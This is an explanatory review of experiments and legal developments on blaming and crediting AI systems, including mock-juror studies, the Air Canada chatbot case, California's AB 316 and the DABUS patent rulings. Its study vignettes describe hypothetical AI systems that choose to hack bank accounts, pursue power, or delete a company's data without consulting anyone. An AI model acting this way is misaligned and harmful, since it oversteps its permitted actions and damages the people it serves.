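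Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave people in the United States a short story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm, or a robot "who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and the season was either dry, so that many people fell ill, or so rainy that nobody did. Each of the 513 participants read one of the twelve versions, then rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

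What Jarvis knew made by far the biggest difference to participants' judgments. They thought it wrong to pollute knowingly and much less wrong to do so unknowingly, and it hardly mattered whether Jarvis was a human employee, a firm or a robot. They blamed the firm about as much as the employee, and the robot slightly less than the employee in three of the four combinations of knowledge and weather.

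People usually blame someone more when a careless act ends badly, but participants blamed the robot *less* when people fell ill than when the rain happened to save them. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. The difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't, so the effect needs further testing.

Their favoured explanation is that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible. When nobody has been hurt they have less reason to look, so they blame the robot freely. If that is right, it weakens the idea that machines could learn from being blamed, because a robot would be criticised less for a risk that injured people than for the same risk when by luck it injured nobody.

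Stuart and Kneer also tested whether participants were speaking loosely when they said that the robot knew. On one screen, participants could agree or disagree that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in inverted commas, that Jarvis was aware, and that Jarvis had information. Anyone who thought that robots know things only in a manner of speaking could have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot, but on average participants showed no such preference.

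### Who chose the hacking?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, by Carro and Lagnado, describes an AI system that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. They ran five experiments in which British and American participants rated each party from 0 to 100. In the first, 50 people gave average blame ratings of 78 to the AI and 45 to the user.

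In the next two experiments, each with about 160 people, Carro and Lagnado varied how much autonomy the AI had and then swapped the roles of human and machine.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack banks, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI set out to gain power, and chose hacking | 49 | 73 |
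| The AI told the human to hack banks, and the human did | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the hacking, except when a human carried out a machine's order. A human who chose to hack got a blame rating of 94, and an AI that made the same choice got 74. The gap was twice as wide for carrying out an order, at 87 for the human and 47 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think humans are freer to refuse. That is a sensible reason to treat the two differently, but it is weaker for AI systems that refuse some requests.

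These participants blamed the AI almost equally whether it had also chosen its own goal or a user had supplied it. They seem to have cared more about who chose the means. Rehak and others, by contrast, deny that AI systems are agents on the grounds that their aims come from outside.

The fourth experiment added the developer, who had either ignored an alarming safety test or never run one. Participants held the developer highly responsible in both cases. Their ratings of the AI hardly changed, but they blamed the user less, especially when the user had only asked for money. In the fifth, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had only asked for money, this description cut the user's blame from 50 to 28, even though the user had done the same thing. Participants could give everyone 100, so they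 didn't have to blame one party less in order to blame another more.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving systems more than human drivers, and one in which they blamed robots more than humans for refusing to sacrifice one person to save several. They also cite Joo (2024), who found that people who see more of a mind in an AI system blame it more and hold the human less accountable. This supports the worry that blaming machines can shield people from blame, although Carro and Lagnado's own participants had no difficulty blaming a developer and an AI together.

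### Where the machine's share goes

Juries can't order an AI system to pay damages, so Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how jurors might reassign the blame they would have given it. They recruited 199 people in the United States as mock jurors and gave each of them two of four cases. In one case, criminals used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, an AI system deleted a business's data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. After learning that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, they divided the 100% again among the other three.

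Of the 190 jurors who had read both cases carefully enough, 69 assigned the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first". People who thought of the AI systems they use every day as having minds were hardly more likely to blame the one in the case.

Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript started from the same division of blame but redistributed the AI's 15% differently. The last column shows what the victim would recover from a $100,000 loss in a state that simply deducts the victim's own share.

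| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

The first juror gave the machine's whole share to the company that deployed it. The second raised everyone else's share in proportion. The third more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's, though the facts hadn't changed. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the machine's share ends up with the victim or the user. This happened in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%) if the company should have absorbed the machine's whole share, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if proportional scaling is fair.

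The argument for assigning the AI system's whole share of fault to the company compares the system to an employee. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer, and the court added the two together. But an employee can be at fault, and a court has to assign that fault to someone. If an AI system can't be at fault, the jurors were wrong to give it 15%, and it isn't obvious that the company should take on that share. The best way to correct the mistake would be to ask again what each person did wrong. On that view, the second juror's answer is defensible, but the third juror would need a reason to blame the victim more than before.

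Even a small shift of blame onto a victim can matter a great deal, because in a state with "contributory negligence" a victim who bears any fault recovers nothing. For cases involving generative AI, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that victims could collect all the compensation due to them from any deployer or user who had been careless. This would help if blame had shifted to a user with no money. It would help less if the victim had been assigned the machine's share of the blame, because courts would still deduct that share.

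### Less credit and the same blame

People who use AI may find it harder to earn credit but just as easy to earn blame. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues trace this to an ordinary difference between blame, which requires only carelessness, and credit, which requires effort, talent or sacrifice.

Many of the same researchers tested this in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, with 1,802 participants in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and put it online. Robin had used an ordinary language model, one trained further on Robin's own earlier writing, or no AI. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation.

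Robin received 19 points less credit (out of 100) in Britain, 25 less in the United States and 12 less in China for using the ordinary model than for writing the post by hand. A programming error spoiled that comparison in Singapore. The reduction in credit for using the personalised model was not statistically significant. Using the personalised model did not reduce the blame for disinformation in any of the three countries, and British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using AI.

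The better evidence for the asymmetry is that using AI lowered Robin's credit but did not change the blame. Robin also got more blame than credit in every condition, but that is weak evidence, because it was true even when Robin wrote the post by hand, and the two ratings used different scales. Every participant read that Robin had only skimmed the post. Someone who spent a week checking an AI system's work might lose less credit, and would be harder to blame.

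Some people will pay to punish those who rely on AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants could spend their own money to destroy what others had earned from a task. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of people who had relied on a language model for the whole task. Claiming to have used no AI didn't reliably protect people's earnings, apparently because others suspected a lie. The study concludes that participants were reacting more to what they inferred about users' characters than to the technology.

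Participants rated only Robin, so we can't tell whether they thought the credit Robin lost belonged to the model, to the people whose writing had trained it, or to nobody. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how people divide credit after Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000. People who saw the AI as more like a human being divided credit and responsibility differently from those who didn't. The researchers also shifted these judgements by calling the system an agent instead of a tool.

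### What ratings can and can't show

People give the same system different amounts of responsibility depending on whether it is called a tool or an agent. At least some of their answers therefore reflect the label, which is a good reason not to infer from such ratings how much credit or blame a machine deserves. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot. Users credited it with understanding and empathy, which revealed more about the users than about the program.

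Some of the ratings may not express moral blame. A participant who gives an AI 74 out of 100 could mean that it deserves reproach, or only that it was the main cause. Carro and Lagnado asked about cause and blame separately, and participants sometimes distinguished them. When the AI hacked banks on a user's orders, participants rated it 62 as a cause and 47 for blame, and rated the user 82 and 87. But nobody asked them whether they expected the machine to feel remorse or make amends, so even 47 may overstate how much moral blame they meant.

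The experiments are much better evidence of what people will do. It is useful for a lawyer to know that describing an AI system as two components can nearly halve the blame on its user, whether or not jurors ought to think that way. Carro and Lagnado also point out that courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm, so ordinary judgements can affect a verdict even when they rest on a mistake about machines.

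People's willingness to blame something doesn't settle whether the law should let them sue it. Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed a company as much as a man, and a robot only slightly less. But a company can own property, pay damages and send somebody to court to explain what it did. A legislature could give an AI system money and a legal representative, but the money and the explanation would still have to come from people.

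### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Its reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, but the airline refused a refund.

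According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The defence became famous as the claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but that was Rivers's description of what the argument implied. The argument would have been poor even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies can't usually disown what their staff tell customers.

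Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that it had carelessly given misleading information, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on this information and lost money. Rivers found that Moffatt had shown all three and awarded $812.02, including interest and fees.

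The chatbot performed badly, because its answer contradicted the policy it was meant to explain, but it was Air Canada that had been careless. Rivers did not have to decide whether a chatbot can be careless. Nor did he need to know how this one worked, which the airline had offered no evidence about.

### California's ban on a defence

California has made a similar rule explicit in section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The bill became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts traces the idea to a 1979 IBM observation that computers can't be accountable.

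The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), knew of no defendant who had yet won with such a defence, and cited Air Canada's attempt as its example. Business groups objected that courts might read the bill as banning *any* evidence about how an AI system behaved. To address this, the final text allows evidence about causation, what the defendant could foresee, and other people's fault.

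The ban leaves open whether AI systems ever do anything by themselves. In the bank-hacking case, it may be true that only the system chose the hacking, but the user can't offer that as a defence. The ban also doesn't make the user liable, since the victims still have to prove their case. The user can reply that no ordinary person would have foreseen the hacking, and that the developer should have tested for it.

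It may be hard to keep the banned argument apart from the permitted ones. A defendant cannot argue that "the system did it on its own" but can argue that "we could not have foreseen that the system would do this," and a skilled lawyer could use much the same evidence for either. But the second argument is about the defendant, so a court can test it by asking what the company knew and which tests it skipped.

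### Defective but not at fault

Moffatt won by showing that Air Canada had been careless. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), European victims of some kinds of harm don't need to show that anyone was careless. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, and the company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer.

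Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. In deciding this, courts may consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

This test resembles the ones philosophers use for a device's performance, but it differs in two ways. Floridi and colleagues hold that a copy of a program can't dysfunction, because every copy is the same. A claim under the directive can still succeed, because a court compares the product with what people can expect and can find every copy defective. The legal test is also narrower because it concerns safety, so a chess program wouldn't be defective merely because it lost every game.

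When a court finds a product defective, it isn't blaming the product, and it need not be blaming the manufacturer either. Suppose an AI system that controls a boiler overheats it and burns down a house, although its maker tested it as thoroughly as could reasonably be expected. The system may still be defective, in which case the maker has to pay for the damage. The directive's preamble justifies liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology. For this kind of harm, liability without fault also makes the responsibility gap much less of a problem, because the victim gets compensation even when nobody is to blame.

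It can't close the gap completely. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) mentions a "development risks" defence, which generally protects a manufacturer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Makers of AI systems may try to use it for failures that no test could have revealed. They will find it harder to argue that the system was fine when they sold it and learned the harmful behaviour later. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), that argument no longer works if the defect came from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. Courts may also presume a defect if a company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, which matters when only the company can examine the model.

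The directive doesn't cover many of the harms that AI systems cause. Moffatt could not have used it, because it excludes purely financial losses. If an AI assistant deletes somebody's family photographs, the owner may be able to claim the cost of recovering them, but a freelance programmer who loses files she uses for work can't. The directive also excludes mere information, such as the contents of an e-book. It isn't clear how courts will apply this exclusion to a chatbot that recommends a fatal dose. The company will want to call the answer information, while the family will say that faulty software produced it. The family seems to have the better case, because the software generated the answer and no author wrote it in advance.

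European countries are writing the EU's new product liability rules into national law at different speeds. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. Ireland had not published a draft law by 4 December. Britain's Law Commission proposed similar rules for software in October 2026, but they are not yet law.

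The European Commission had also proposed a separate directive to help people sue over AI when they do have to prove fault, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and argues for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties are divided. A Green MEP who wants such rules said that people don't call a dangerous product innovative, using the example of a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

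Italy has made its own rules. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that lets courts presume that an AI system caused a harm unless the defendant proves otherwise. The decree also makes it a crime for a person to leave out required safeguards or human oversight of a high-risk system when this endangers life or safety.

### Inventions without an inventor

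Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has tested whether the law will credit a machine with an invention. He applied for patents in several countries and named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the sole inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor, because the Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual". The UK Supreme Court also ruled against him in 2023. It assumed for the sake of argument that DABUS had come up with the inventions by itself, as Thaler said, but still held that DABUS was not an inventor.

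So neither court decided whether a machine can invent something in the ordinary sense. Someone who thinks DABUS did all the work can still accept both judgments as interpretations of statute.

Thaler also failed to register copyright in a picture that he said another of his systems, the Creativity Machine, had made without him. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that the author of a copyright work must be human. It pointed to other parts of the Copyright Act, under which authors own property, leave heirs and have lifetimes that are used to calculate how long copyright lasts. Its reasons did not depend on how good the picture was or how the machine produced it. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but the court refused to consider this because he had given up the argument earlier.

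*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that an author usually has rights in a work, as well as having made it and being answerable for it. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) argues that answering for the work is the essential part, so an author must be a human being who can defend the work, respond to criticism, and revise or withdraw it. This view suits scientific papers well but poems less so, since many people would say that a poet who refuses ever to discuss her poems is still their author.

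Most people who use AI claim the credit for themselves, so the more practical question is how much a human must contribute. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that copyright depends on the person's labour or creativity, and that a work with too little of either has no author. The US Patent and Trademark Office's 2024 guidance required a human to have contributed significantly to the invention. In November 2025, the office replaced it with guidance that treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. Examiners now ask only whether a human conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the whole thing.

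Calling the AI a tool avoids having to compare its contribution with the human's, but it doesn't help much when the idea first appears in the machine's output. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the model gives her one, with instructions for making it. She now has the whole invention in mind. If a colleague had given her the same answer, the colleague would be the inventor and she would not. If a microscope had shown her something unexpected, she might well be the inventor, because she would have had to work out what it meant. The model's answer seems more like the colleague's, and if the law treats it that way, the molecule has no inventor.

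The law treats harm and success differently. When a machine causes harm, courts look for a person who should pay, but when it makes something valuable, they may find that no person can own it, and then anyone may be free to use it. This tempts a company to call its model a mere tool when applying for a patent and an independent agent when somebody sues. California now bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted independently, but a company that wants a patent still has a strong incentive to play down what the model did.
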